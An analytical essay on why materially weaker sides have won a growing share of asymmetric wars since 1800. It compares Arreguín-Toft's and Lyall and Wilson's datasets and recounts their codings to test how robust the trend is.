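# Why weaker sides have won more asymmetric wars since 1800

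## What counts as a weak side, and what counts as winning

An asymmetric conflict is a war in which one side has far more material power than the other, meaning countable resources such as people, soldiers, factories and fuel. Realist scholars of international relations expect these resources to largely decide who wins, so a side outmatched ten to one should almost never win. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft tested this expectation against wars fought since 1800 in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), and later extended the count in a book of the same title. Strong sides won more than twice as many asymmetric wars as weak sides did, so material power does help. But weak sides won much more often than such a large gap in power would suggest, and their share of victories rose in every successive half-century.

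How puzzling this is depends on the definitions. "Weak" needs a measure, and "won" can mean at least three different things.

### Weak compared with whom

Arreguín-Toft multiplies each side's population by the size of its armed forces at the start of the war. He then halves the stronger side's product, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. He calls the war asymmetric if the halved figure is still at least five times the other side's, which means a ratio of at least ten to one before halving.

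Vietnam shows how the arithmetic works. In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million in its armed forces, while North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 in its forces. The two products differ by a factor of about 100, and halving the American one leaves roughly 50 to 1. (With allies included, Arreguín-Toft gets 53 to 1.)

Multiplying population by troop numbers makes a gap look bigger than either measure does alone. The United States had about ten times as many people and about ten times as many soldiers as North Vietnam, which gives a ratio of about a hundred to one. A country with a little over three times its opponent's population and troops passes the ten-to-one threshold. Other scholars use an even lower threshold. T. V. Paul, who studied why weak states start wars against strong ones, required a ratio of only two to one.

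The measure covers what a side could have used in the war, whether or not it did. The United States counts as the strong side in Vietnam even though it never put half its people and half its forces into the war.

It also describes a pair of opponents, so no country is weak or strong on its own. Arreguín-Toft's example is Italy in 1935, which was weak beside Nazi Germany and strong beside Ethiopia, the country it invaded that year. A side that is weak in this sense may still have better generals and more determined soldiers, and some explanations of its victories rely on those advantages.

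### Insurgents and incumbents

Many weak sides have no state of their own. An insurgency is a protracted violent struggle by a non-state group against the authority that governs a territory. Political scientists call that authority the incumbent, and its effort to defeat the insurgents counterinsurgency. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) uses the terms this way and gives the Huk rebellion in the Philippines as one example. The Philippine government, the incumbent, crushed the Huk insurgents in a counterinsurgency that lasted from 1946 to 1951. An incumbent can also be a foreign power, as Britain was until 1967 in Aden, now in southern Yemen.

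In guerrilla warfare, small mobile groups strike and withdraw, avoid pitched battle where they can, and try to win over at least part of the civilian population. Napoleon's regular troops faced it in Spain from 1808 to 1814. Guerrillas need somewhere to hide, whether forest, mountains or a friendly country across the border, and civilians who will supply food, information and recruits.

These categories overlap but are not the same. Italy's invasion of Ethiopia was an asymmetric conflict between two states. A civil war may involve no guerrillas if both sides field regular armies. *The Challenges of Next-Gen Insurgency* treats insurgency as a strategy, which a group can take up or drop. Many wars mix methods, and Lyall and Wilson include such a war if its guerrilla campaign lasted longer than its conventional phase.

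Arreguín-Toft selects wars by the material gap between the two sides, while Lyall and Wilson select them by how the rebels fought. Lyall and Wilson set no minimum ratio of power, so a "weak side" in their data is a guerrilla force that opposes a government, whatever the size of the gap between them. This difference matters when comparing their counts.

### Three meanings of winning

The most literal way to win a war is to destroy the enemy's army. The Allies did this to Germany in 1945, and the German government and people accepted that they had lost. An essay in War on the Rocks contrasts that case with Iraq in 2003, where American forces took Baghdad and the regime fell, but the Iraqi people did not regard themselves as defeated and the war went on in another form.

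A side can also win by getting the political result it fought for, whatever happened in battle. Lyall and Wilson score insurgencies this way. They count a win for the incumbent if it destroys the insurgent organization or ends the war without making political concessions, as Britain did in the second Boer War (1899–1902). They count a draw if the incumbent grants some demands but not all, as Colombia's government did when it settled with the M-19 insurgents, who laid down their arms and became a political party. They count a loss if the incumbent concedes everything or nearly everything, as they judge Britain did in Aden.

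They leave battlefield measures, such as casualty ratios, out of the scoring, partly because the figures are poor but mostly because they think guerrilla wars depend on the support of the population. Their example is the FLN, which fought France for Algerian independence. It was militarily ineffective but won through its influence on politics inside France.

The third way to win is to outlast an opponent who can leave. Henry Kissinger, whom Richard Nixon had just chosen as his national security adviser, gave the best-known statement of this idea in *The Vietnam Negotiations* (1969), where he wrote that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose", whereas a conventional army loses if it does not win. Outlasting the enemy often also achieves the political aim, though sometimes only after a long delay. When Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, the mujahideen who had fought them still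 faced years of war against the Afghan government.

In Vietnam, the United States won in some of these senses and lost in others. The American colonel Harry Summers (1982) wrote in *On Strategy* that the US Army succeeded in everything it set out to do in tactics and logistics. By his account, it moved almost a million soldiers a year in and out of the country at the height of the war, and it threw back its opponents with terrible losses in one engagement after another. The book opens with a conversation in Hanoi, in which an American colonel tells a North Vietnamese colonel that his side never defeated the Americans on the battlefield. The North Vietnamese colonel replies that this may be so, "but it is also irrelevant". *The Enduring Lessons of Vietnam* (Clemis, 2025) leaves open whether the exchange took place. Summers's footnote dates it to 25 April 1975 and names the speakers as himself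 and a Colonel Tu, so the account rests on one participant's memory.

The reply makes sense given what Hanoi wanted from each of its enemies. *Who Won the Vietnam War and Why It Matters* describes North Vietnam's aims as total against the government in Saigon, which it meant to abolish, and limited against the United States, which only had to go home and abandon its ally. The limited aim did not require major victories in battle. Clemis calls the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam in 1968, a crushing military defeat for the communists that nonetheless pushed Washington from escalation towards withdrawal. The last American military personnel left after the 1973 agreement. Two years later, North Vietnamese armored units broke through the gates of the presidential palace in Saigon.

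Hanoi outlasted the American army and defeated the South Vietnamese one. An essay in the Wilson Quarterly disputes the common picture of guerrillas beating a superpower, on the grounds that American and South Vietnamese forces decimated the Viet Cong, the southern guerrillas, after Tet, and that the final victory came from a conventional armored assault on the South. That is a good objection to treating Vietnam as a pure guerrilla success. It is a much weaker argument that the United States won, because the American aim was a South Vietnam that could survive as an independent, noncommunist state.

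Anyone who counts victories has to decide how to classify wars that nobody clearly won. Arreguín-Toft codes stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side. Lyall and Wilson keep draws as a separate outcome but add them to the incumbent's losses when they plot the long-run trend. In both counts, a success for the weak side may mean only that the strong side failed to win. That is a fair test of the claim that overwhelming material power brings victory, but it gives weak sides a better record than counting only their outright victories would.

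### The Correlates of War project

Most counts of this kind start from the same body of data. J. David Singer, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, founded the Correlates of War project in 1963, and the historian Melvin Small soon joined him. According to the Correlates of War Project's *History*, they wanted to study war scientifically and found that they first had to settle what a "state" and a "war" were. Their answer, in its current form, is that a war is sustained combat between organized armed forces that kills at least 1,000 combatants within twelve months. One-sided massacres fall outside the definition. The lists begin in 1816, after the Napoleonic Wars, and Sarkees, in *The COW Typology of War*, sorts the entries into four groups:

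- inter-state wars, between two or more states;
- extra-state wars, between a state and a non-state opponent outside its borders, including colonial wars;
- intra-state wars, within one state;
- non-state wars, between groups that are not states and outside the territory of any single one.

When a war's main combatants change, the project may move it to another category by closing one entry and opening a new one. It lists Vietnam as a civil war from 1960 and as an inter-state war from February 1965, when the United States began bombing the North. It lists the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an inter-state war of about six weeks, and the fight against the Iraqi resistance that followed as a separate extra-state war. What most people would call one war can therefore have two entries with different results.

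Small and Singer had no formula for deciding who won. They followed the consensus of specialists, and Sarkees reports that they found this difficult in only a few cases. The later lists also allow for compromises, stalemates and wars that shrink below the threshold without ending. In *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, Stam, Reiter and Horowitz (2014) applied the project's own rules to its 95 inter-state wars and concluded that more than 30 percent needed at least one basic fact corrected, such as who took part, who started the war or how it ended.

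The project also publishes a measure of material power, the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* covers the years 1816 to 2022 and combines six figures for each state:

- total population
- urban population
- military personnel
- military expenditure
- iron and steel production
- energy consumption

For each figure, the project calculates the state's share of the total for all states in that year. The score is the unweighted average of the six shares, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A state with shares of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 7.6 percent scores 0.031, meaning that it holds about 3 percent of the world's material capabilities on this measure.

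The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) lists location, terrain, the quality of political institutions and the competence of military leaders among the things the index does not measure directly. The index was not designed to be the best predictor of success in war. The documentation defines power as the ability to exercise and resist influence, and warns that power and material capabilities "are not identical". This distinction keeps the question of why weaker sides win from being circular. If "strong" meant "able to get its way", the winner of every war would be the strong side by definition.

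The scores depend on historical records, which get worse towards 1816. Recent scores can also be wrong. A single mistyped figure for Russian troops in 2000 gave Russia a score of 0.11 instead of 0.05. The index covers only states, so insurgent movements have no score. Arreguín-Toft's cruder measure, which multiplies population by the size of the armed forces, is easier to apply to insurgents, although for many civil and colonial wars nobody recorded how many troops took part.

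### The proposed causes

Scholars have offered several explanations for the victories of weak sides, for their growing frequency, or for both:

- The strong side has less at stake than the weak side and so gives up sooner, as Andrew Mack argued in 1975.
- Outcomes depend on whether the two sides fight in the same way or in opposite ways, and opposite ways, which favor the weak side, have become more common.
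- Armies that came to rely on vehicles lost the daily contact with local people that had helped them tell insurgents from civilians.
- Nationalism made people more willing to risk death to be rid of foreign rule.
- European governments gave up their colonial empires after 1945, and some wars that they would once have fought to the end became withdrawals.
- Outside governments gave weak sides money, weapons and refuge.

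Arreguín-Toft also considers two other possible explanations: that democracies fight such wars less effectively than authoritarian states, and that the spread of modern small arms made conquest and occupation too expensive.

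## Two datasets that show the rise

Each of these explanations assumes that weak sides win more often than they once did. Most of the evidence comes from two lists of wars. Arreguín-Toft collected wars between very unequal sides, and Lyall and Wilson collected guerrilla wars against governments. On both lists, the stronger side won about four in five wars in the nineteenth century but at most half in recent decades.

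### Wars between very unequal sides

Arreguín-Toft's 2001 list contains 197 wars. He examined the history of each war in the Correlates of War data, mainly in the edition that Singer and Small published as *Resort to Arms*, and took further data from two histories of guerrilla warfare. A war qualified if it caused an average of at least 1,000 battle deaths a year and met the ten-to-one threshold, which becomes five to one once he halves the strong side's figure. Vietnam's ratio after halving was about 50 to 1, roughly ten times the five-to-one threshold.

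Arreguín-Toft deliberately set a high threshold for asymmetry. A ten percent advantage technically makes a war asymmetric, but nobody would be surprised if a slightly stronger country narrowly lost. He wanted gaps so large that material power should outweigh luck, leadership and everything else. He also excluded the few wars in which the two sides' forces moved sharply towards equality before the end, so a weak side that won by becoming strong does not count as a weak winner.

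Population times troops is a crude measure, and he chose it partly because better ones do not go back far enough, since nobody kept figures for gross national product before the 1920s. He left out technology, treating it as something that multiplies or divides a side's power, not as part of that power. He accepted that this does not properly account for nuclear weapons or the difference between sea and land power, but thought the effect on the whole list was marginal.

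"Strong" on this list therefore mostly means "big". The list counts the Sino-Japanese War of 1894–95, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and the Six-Day War of 1967 as failures of the strong side, which makes China, Russia and the Arab coalition the strong sides and Japan and Israel the weak ones. In each case a modern regular army beat a larger opponent, unlike the peasant guerrillas many people picture when they read about the weak defeating the strong.

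Stalemates and unfinished wars count as failures for the strong side, so the Korean War, which ended in 1953 with the peninsula still divided, is also counted as one. But the charts label all the strong side's failures as victories for the weak side.

The 2005 book gives these results by half-century:

| Wars that began in | Number of wars | Strong side won | Strong side did not win |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
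| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 51.2% |

The first row covers less than its label suggests, because only one war on the 2001 list, Spain's war in Peru, began before 1816, when the Correlates of War lists start.

The percentages correspond to 4, 16, 15 and 22 wars that the strong side failed to win. The increase between the first two rows is much less certain than the later rise. If the strong side had failed to win three more of the 34 earliest wars, the difference between those rows would disappear. To bring the last row back to the level of 1850–1899, 13 of the 22 strong-side failures since 1950 would have to be reversed.

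The choice of fifty-year periods does not create the trend either. Arreguín-Toft reports the same overall pattern when he divides the wars into ten-year or five-year periods, and says he preferred half-centuries because they put more wars in each period and show the trend more clearly. The 2001 article used a slightly different set of wars, and a tally of its appendix gives nearly the same result. The strong side failed to win 4 of 32 wars in the first half-century, then 15 of 78, 15 of 42 and 23 of 45. (One of the last 45 has no recorded outcome.)

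Unfinished wars are hard to score in any such count. The book's full list runs to 2003 and has 200 wars, two more than the table, because it adds the American-led wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The weak side won 57 of the 200, or 28.5 percent. The table's four half-centuries already account for all 57, so the book must have counted both added wars as victories for the strong side, although fighting continued in both countries when the book was published. The two wars don't change the trend, but they show how much a war's score can depend on when it is assigned.

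### Guerrilla wars against governments

Lyall and Wilson did not ask how unequal the two sides were. Their 286 insurgencies, fought between 1800 and 2005, had to meet these conditions:

- The war caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 casualties on each side.
- The rebels were not a state, and they used a guerrilla strategy.
- The war was over by 1 January 2006.

The 1,000 deaths did not have to fall within one year, so a long, slow insurgency can qualify even if it falls short of Arreguín-Toft's annual average. The minimum of 100 casualties on each side excludes massacres. The cut-off date excludes the insurgency that followed the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which Lyall and Wilson studied separately.

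Lyall and Wilson took candidate insurgencies from four existing datasets: the Correlates of War list of wars within states, a civil-war list by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's list of armed conflicts, and the Political Instability Task Force's list of internal wars. Only the Correlates of War list goes back much before 1945. For earlier insurgencies, they had to search military encyclopedias and histories of guerrilla warfare, and they kept a war only if the record clearly showed how the rebels fought and how many people died. Nearly half of the final list, 135 insurgencies, appears in none of the four datasets.

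They found 105 insurgencies before 1900 and say this is surely too few. Rebel groups that governments wiped out, sometimes along with the societies they came from, may have left no usable records. If most of the missing insurgencies ended that way, governments did even better in the nineteenth century than the list indicates, and their later decline was steeper. That is a reasonable guess, though some of the missing insurgencies may have been small rebellions that distant governments quietly gave up on.

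They score each war as a win, a draw or a loss for the government, depending on how much it conceded. Argentina's defeat of the ERP, a left-wing guerrilla group, between 1973 and 1977 is a win. Djibouti's war with Afar rebels in the 1990s is a draw. The rebels, who had wanted to secede, gave up their armed struggle, and two of their leaders joined the cabinet. The Chinese Nationalists' defeat by the Communists in 1949 is a loss.

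Lyall and Wilson then compared the record before and after the First World War, separately for great powers and for all other states. They used the Correlates of War definition of a great power, which covers Britain, France, Russia and Germany, and several other states for part of the period. The United States, for example, counts only from 1898, and China only from 1950.

The great powers defeated about 81 percent of their insurgent opponents before the First World War and 40 percent after it. Other states defeated 80 percent before and 33 percent after. Lyall and Wilson calculate that chance alone would produce differences this large about once in ten thousand tries.

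The great powers' own success rate fell by half, so governments did not lose more often only because more of them were weak. Dozens of new states appeared in the twentieth century, many of them poor and badly administered, but their defeats are not counted in the great powers' figures.

Governments did best in 1850–75. Lyall and Wilson find that their performance began to decline in the 1870s and fell steeply after the First World War, and they link both changes to how armies moved and supplied themselves.

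The 60 percent of later wars that the great powers did not win include draws as well as losses, and Lyall and Wilson note that draws have made up a growing share of outcomes since the 1960s. Governments have clearly become less likely to crush a guerrilla movement without conceding anything. Many governments that fail to do this still survive, as Djibouti's did, by giving the rebels part of what they wanted.

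### The two lists side by side

| | Arreguín-Toft | Lyall and Wilson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the list includes | 197 wars, 1800–1998, with a power ratio of at least 5 to 1 after halving the strong side's figure; any style of fighting | 286 insurgencies, 1800–2005, in which rebels used guerrilla warfare; any power ratio |
| Deaths required | 1,000 in battle per year, on average | 1,000 in battle, with 100 casualties on each side |
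| What counts as a win for the strong side or government | Victory; stalemates and unfinished wars count as failures | Destroying the insurgents or conceding nothing; draws are a separate score, and the list leaves out unfinished wars |
| Where the turn falls | Decline in every half-century, largest after 1950 | Peak in 1850–75, steep decline after the First World War |

The two lists overlap only partly. Lyall and Wilson name nine wars as examples when they explain their scores. Four of these are also on Arreguín-Toft's 2001 list: the second Boer War, the Huk rebellion, the American war in Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Both datasets record the same result for all four. The other five, which include Aden and the Chinese civil war of 1945–49, are not on his list. At least six of his 23 strong-side failures since 1950 were wars between regular armies, such as Korea and the Arab-Israeli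 wars, and would not belong in Lyall and Wilson's dataset of insurgencies.

Lyall and Wilson also leave out unfinished wars, which the government has not yet won, so recent governments have a slightly better record in their data than they would under Arreguín-Toft's rule.

The dates of the turn look further apart than they are. Arreguín-Toft's third period runs from 1900 to 1949, so it includes both world wars and cannot show whether either of them was a turning point. Regrouping the wars in his 2001 appendix by the year they began gives a better comparison:

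- Before 1918, the strong side won 99 of 124 wars, or 80 percent.
- From 1918 to 1944, it won 15 of 21, or 71 percent.
- From 1945, it won 25 of the 51 whose outcome he recorded, or 49 percent.

The figure for the years before 1918 is almost identical to Lyall and Wilson's 80 and 81 percent, but the lists differ somewhat after that. In Arreguín-Toft's, strong sides did only a little worse between the world wars than before, and most of the drop came after 1945. The 21 interwar wars are too few to be sure of this. Different results in three of them would have moved the interwar figure by 14 percentage points.

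Lyall and Wilson's two averages also don't prove that the turn came with the First World War. About 170 of their insurgencies date from after 1917, and at least 135 of those from 1945 or later, so their "after" figures mostly describe the period since the Second World War. A collapse that began in 1945 could have produced much the same averages as one that began in 1918. The timing matters for choosing between causes, because armies began to mechanize during the First World War, whereas most colonial empires broke up after the Second.

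### How much the agreement is worth

Each list has a weakness that could have produced a false trend, and the other list lacks that weakness.

Arreguín-Toft's dataset combines very different kinds of war. If guerrillas had always been hard to beat and regular armies always easy, strong sides would have lost more often as guerrilla wars became a larger share of the total, even with the same chances in each kind of war. Lyall and Wilson criticize this mixing because conventional and guerrilla wars may have different causes of victory. They also call the ten-to-one threshold arbitrary and suspect that it biases the selection of wars. But their own list includes only wars involving guerrillas and uses no such threshold, and governments' success rate still fell by half or more. Neither a change in the mix of guerrilla and conventional wars nor the threshold can explain that decline.

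Their list has the opposite limitation. It sets no minimum for how much stronger the government must be, so governments might have begun to lose because their opponents were no longer so weak. Arreguín-Toft's list partly addresses this possibility, since every war on it met the same large minimum ratio of power at the start. But typical ratios could still have fallen from, say, a hundred to one to fifteen to one without any war dropping off the list. The measure also ignores weapons, so it would not show whether a weak side had acquired better ones. Even so, the trend appears both in a list limited to one style of fighting and in one that sets a minimum power gap.

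The agreement between the two datasets is weaker evidence because they share a source. Arreguín-Toft relied chiefly on the Correlates of War data, and Lyall and Wilson also drew on it. Lyall and Wilson's other three starting points may be less independent than they look. Sambanis (2004), in *What Is Civil War?*, examined about a dozen civil war datasets and concluded that most involved no original historical research and depended heavily on the Correlates of War. If the original coders missed or misdated a war, several datasets can repeat the error, and their agreement about that war is then no evidence that they are right. The 135 insurgencies that Lyall and Wilson found elsewhere are the best protection against this problem, because their inclusion could not have resulted from an error in the Correlates of War.

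The older data omit many of the colonial wars that make up so much of the nineteenth-century record. Sarkees explains that *Resort to Arms* included a colonial or imperial war only if the state itself lost an average of at least 1,000 dead a year. It did not count deaths on the other side because so often nobody had recorded them. This rule excluded conflicts in which a European army destroyed an African or Asian force while losing a few dozen of its own men. When the project later began to count the dead on both sides, the number of colonial and imperial wars in the data rose significantly.

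The stronger side usually won campaigns in which its losses were so small. Leaving these campaigns out removes victories from its early record, as the omission of rebellions missing from Lyall and Wilson's data probably does. Both gaps make the strong side's nineteenth-century record look worse than it was, and the later fall look smaller. They are a reason to distrust the exact percentages, but a poor explanation for the trend.

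Even with better records, every dataset would still cover the same nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Both lists count the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan as a failure of the strong side, but it is a single event, and a third list would include it again. Agreement between the lists can show that the rise is not an accident of how someone chose or scored the wars, but not that weak sides would have done as well in a century without two world wars, the end of the European empires and a rivalry between two superpowers.

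## How far the rise holds up under other counts and codings

Arreguín-Toft recorded an outcome for 44 wars that began in 1950 or later, and the strong side failed in 23 of them. With so few wars, a handful of debatable codings could account for much of the rise. The appendix to his 2001 paper lists the name, dates and outcome of every war, so anyone who disagrees with a coding can change it and recount.

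### Draws counted as defeats

Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates as failures of the strong side, so the weak side's apparent success rate can rise even if weak sides win no more often than before. Suppose that in one period strong sides win 80 of 100 wars, weak sides win 10, and 10 end in a draw. In a later period of 100 wars, strong sides win 55, weak sides again win 10, and 35 end in a draw. The weak side's apparent success rate rises from 20 to 45 percent.

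Draws became more common. The political scientist Page Fortna, in *Where Have All the Victories Gone?* (2009), found that clear victories became rarer in wars between states after 1945 and in civil wars after the Cold War. Her finding covers wars between evenly matched sides as well as unequal ones, so some of the fall in strong-side victories may reflect a change in how wars in general end.

At least four of the 23 failures were draws: the Korean War, the war between India and Pakistan in 1965, the fighting between Israel and Egypt in 1969–70, and the border clashes between China and Vietnam in 1985–87. Without them, the strong side failed in 19 of 40 wars, or 48 percent instead of 52.

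Some other wars ended in bargains that are hard to score either way. Greek Cypriot rebels fought Britain for union with Greece but got an independent Cyprus instead, and Arreguín-Toft scores this outcome as a British failure. He also lists Cyprus among eight wars whose outcomes depended partly on conciliation (offers such as amnesty, power sharing or political reform). He scores two others in that group, the Malayan emergency and the Moro war in the Philippines, as victories for the strong side.

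### Counts of outright insurgent victories

A better test is to count only the wars that insurgents won. The military historian Max Boot did this for a history of guerrilla warfare. He found that about a quarter of insurgencies between 1775 and 1945 achieved most or all of their aims, compared with 40 percent since 1945, according to *Fighting an insurgency requires patience, restraint and a good public-relations strategy* (The Economist, 2013). Boot's database, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Invisible Armies Insurgency Tracker*, runs to 2012 and starts early enough to include the American Revolution and the Haitian slave revolt, two insurgent successes that began before the other lists do.

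Insurgents win outright more often than they used to, but this increase is much smaller than the fall in government victories. Boot's figure for outright insurgent wins rose by about 15 percentage points. In Lyall and Wilson's data, the share of insurgencies that governments failed to defeat rose by 40 points or more, from about 20 percent to between 60 and 67 percent. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover different wars and split the period at different dates, but it suggests that draws and partial settlements make up more than half of the change in Lyall and Wilson's data.

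Counts limited to recent decades fit this reading. In *How Insurgencies End* (2010), Ben Connable and Martin Libicki sorted 73 finished insurgencies, nearly all of them since 1945, into 28 government victories, 26 insurgent victories and 19 mixed results. Insurgents won 36 percent of these wars, but governments failed to win 62 percent, which includes the mixed results. How strong guerrillas look therefore depends on which percentage a writer cites.

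Stoker, in *A Contrarian View*, uses one of the lower figures. He cites Dupuy Institute research that found insurgents won 41 percent of 63 insurgencies since the Second World War, and argues that insurgencies generally lose. He is right, and this usefully corrects the popular idea that guerrillas are invincible. But it is consistent with a rise in their success rate, since Boot's figure for the years before 1945 was about a quarter.

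The results depend on which wars are counted as well as how they are scored. RAND, an American research organization, first compared 30 insurgencies that began and ended between 1978 and 2008. This excluded Britain's earlier campaigns in Malaya and Kenya, and every insurgency still going on in 2008. RAND later expanded the set to all 71 insurgencies completed between 1944 and 2010, which added the British campaigns but still left out unfinished insurgencies.

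Even when every war is scored accurately, the definition of success can affect which cause appears to matter. Zhukov built a dataset of counterinsurgency campaigns from 1804 to 2004 and tried two definitions. Under the lenient one, a government succeeds if it contains the insurgents' ability to keep fighting, and democracies do best. The stricter one also requires the government to control and secure the contested territory, and under it the power of the state predicts success far better than whether it is a democracy.

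### What population times troops misses

Some weak sides on Arreguín-Toft's list were weak only by his measure. Israel was the supposedly weak side in three of the 23 strong-side failures since 1950: the Six-Day War of 1967, the fighting with Egypt in 1969–70 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973. Israel had far fewer people than its opponents, but it had well-trained pilots and tank crews, which the measure ignores.

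The same problem arises with China in the nineteenth century. The appendix scores the Second Opium War (1856–60) and the Sino-French War (1884–85) as failures of the strong side. Britain and France won the first, and France secured control of northern Vietnam in the second. The scores make sense only if China was the strong side, as it was in the Sino-Japanese War of 1894–95.

In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley uses China's defeats by Britain and Japan to argue that measures of total resources exaggerate the power of large, poor countries. Such countries spend most of what they produce on feeding and governing their people and have little left for war. Beckley instead multiplies a country's gross domestic product (GDP) by its GDP per person to estimate roughly what it can spare. This would help with China and Israel, but few insurgent movements have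 a measured GDP.

The standard index of material capabilities also predicts outcomes poorly. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) tested the capability ratio, which compares two states' scores on that index, and found that it predicted the outcomes of militarized disputes barely better than random guessing. They then used machine learning to build a new score from the same data, and it predicted outcomes about ten times as well. The raw figures for people, soldiers and industry evidently contain information about who will prevail, but the usual formula loses most of it.

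This result is weaker evidence against the claim about weak sides than it may look. Militarized disputes include threats and shows of force that never become wars, and they usually involve two states. The new score is also a poor measure of weakness because it was fitted to past outcomes. The kinds of states that tended to win would tend to get high scores, so victories by the weak would disappear partly because of how the score was made.

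A bad measure can produce a rising trend only if it gets worse over time, or if the wars it handles badly become more common. Leaving out Israel's three wars lowers the strong side's failure rate since 1950 to 49 percent (20 of 41), and leaving out China's three wars lowers the rate for 1850–99 from 19 to 16 percent. With both changes, the difference between the periods stays at about 33 points.

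Leaving out wars between states makes the rise steeper. By a rough sorting, 16 of the 44 wars since 1950 were between states, and the strong side failed in six of them: the four draws, the Six-Day War and the Yom Kippur War. It failed in 17 of the other 28, or 61 percent. (Vietnam is among the 28 because so much of it was a guerrilla war.) Leaving out wars between states in 1850–99 gives a failure rate of about 17 percent for that period. The trend therefore does not depend on the wars in which the label "weak" is most doubtful. In 11 of the 23 failures since 1950, the strong side was a European power, the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, and it was richer than its opponent by any measure.

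Weapons are harder to account for because no version of the list corrects for changes in weak sides' weapons. In *Arreguín-Toft, Ivan. How the Weak Win Wars*, a review of the 2005 book, Souva (2007) criticizes the book for testing the spread of arms only by asking whether the weak side had outside help. Weak sides could also buy weapons. Souva cites the historian Jonathan Grant, who showed that British, French, German and Austrian firms were already selling arms around the world in the age of imperialism, even to countries their own governments disliked. If weak sides acquired better weapons over time, a ten-to-one advantage in people and troops would have meant less in 1960 than in 1860. But the trade Grant describes flourished while strong sides were still winning about four wars in five, so access to modern weapons cannot have been enough by itself.

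### Scores that later events changed

Every score also depends on the end date assigned to the war. The appendix dates the Tamil rebellion in Sri Lanka from 1983 to 1990 and scores it as a failure for the strong side. Fighting resumed in 1990, and in May 2009 the Sri Lankan army destroyed the Tamil Tigers, the main rebel force, and killed their leader. The first Chechen war, which ended in 1996 with a Russian withdrawal, has the same score. Russian troops returned in 1999, captured the capital, Grozny, within months and put a loyal Chechen government in charge.

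The entry for East Timor, dated 1974 to 1975, is a stranger case. It also counts as a strong-side failure, although Indonesia invaded in December 1975, annexed the territory the next year and held it until 1999. The score may reflect continuing resistance, or the entry may refer to the end of Portuguese rule. It is misleading as a description of 1975, though it matches the eventual outcome, since the East Timorese voted for independence in 1999 and gained it in 2002.

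Later events also count against some of the strong side's victories. Arreguín-Toft scores the war in Western Sahara as a strong-side win ending in 1983, but Morocco and the Polisario Front, the independence movement there, kept fighting until a 1991 ceasefire that left the territory's status unsettled. By his own rule, that is a stalemate and so a failure for the strong side. He also gives the Philippine government a victory over the Moro rebels in 1980, but Moro groups fought on for decades and won an autonomous region under a 2014 peace agreement. Changing these two scores would cancel out the changes for the Tamils and the Chechens.

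Recounting the appendix under different rules gives these results for wars that began in 1950 or later:

| Rule | Strong side did not win | Wars counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores as published | 23 | 44 | 52% |
| Leave out the four clear draws | 19 | 40 | 48% |
| Leave out Israel's three wars as the weak side | 20 | 41 | 49% |
| Leave out all wars between states | 17 | 28 | 61% |
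| Score the Tamil and first Chechen wars as strong-side wins | 21 | 44 | 48% |
| Also score the six failures between states, and East Timor, as strong-side wins | 14 | 44 | 32% |

The last row resolves nine doubtful cases in favor of the strong side and none in favor of the weak side, which is harsher than the evidence justifies. Even then, the failure rate is 32 percent, compared with 19 percent for 1850–99, though with samples this small the gap could be due to chance. The rise on this list holds up under any one of the objections, but someone who accepted all of them could reasonably doubt it.

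### Wars missing from the lists

The nineteenth-century wars missing from both lists were probably mostly easy victories for the stronger side. To remove the trend, they would have to be mostly wars that the stronger side failed to win. If governments won 80 percent of Lyall and Wilson's 105 insurgencies before 1900, they won 84. To bring the success rate down to 40 percent, historians would have to have missed another 105 insurgencies, and governments would have to have failed to win any of them. That is very unlikely, because rebels who win tend to found governments, and governments write histories that would record those wars.

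A more serious problem is that the wars that occur are not a random sample of possible wars. A weak side that expects to be crushed may submit without fighting, and a strong side that expects a long and damaging war may decide not to fight. If the wars that strong sides would win easily stop happening, their record gets worse even though their chances in any given war are unchanged.

For example, suppose a strong side wins 95 percent of easy wars and 50 percent of hard ones. If it fights 60 easy wars and 40 hard ones, it wins 77 percent of them. If it later fights only 10 easy wars but still fights 40 hard ones, it wins 59 percent.

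The mix of asymmetric wars probably changed over the period. Arreguín-Toft's appendix lists 78 wars that began in 1850–99 but only 45 that began in 1950 or later, although there were many more states by then. The earlier group includes many short campaigns of conquest, such as Britain's third war in Burma (1885–86) and its war against the Matabele in southern Africa (1893). By 1950, European states had stopped conquering new colonies, and many of their remaining wars were attempts to keep the colonies they had.

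Comparing wars fought in the same place is a partial check, since at least the terrain stays the same. Britain failed in Afghanistan in 1838–42, but the appendix lists the wars there in 1878–80 and 1919 as British victories. The Soviet Union and the United States later failed there. Russia took 29 years to subdue the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus, including the Chechens, in the Murid War of 1830–59. It failed in Chechnya in 1994–96 and succeeded in the war that began in 1999. Afghanistan fits a real decline in the strong side's chances better than Chechnya does, but two places are too few to show whether the decline is real.

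Weak sides also choose when to start some wars. T. V. Paul found 20 wars since 394 BC that the weaker side had started, and 11 of them are on Arreguín-Toft's list. Arreguín-Toft cites Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 as an example of a weak side striking first for limited aims, although by his formula Egypt and its allies were the strong side in that war. Leaders who start a war can pick a moment when their chances are unusually good, so their results are poor evidence of how weak sides do when they are attacked.

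Finally, death thresholds exclude conflicts that governments kept small. The conflict in Northern Ireland killed about 3,500 people over three decades, far below Arreguín-Toft's threshold of an average of 1,000 battle deaths a year. If modern police and intelligence services stop more rebellions before they become wars, the count omits those successes and includes only the wars that governments failed to prevent.

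Selection of this kind is the strongest reason to be careful about the trend. Strong sides may win less often partly because they no longer fight the kinds of wars they used to win. The recent failures are still real, and a government considering a war today will probably face one of the harder kind.
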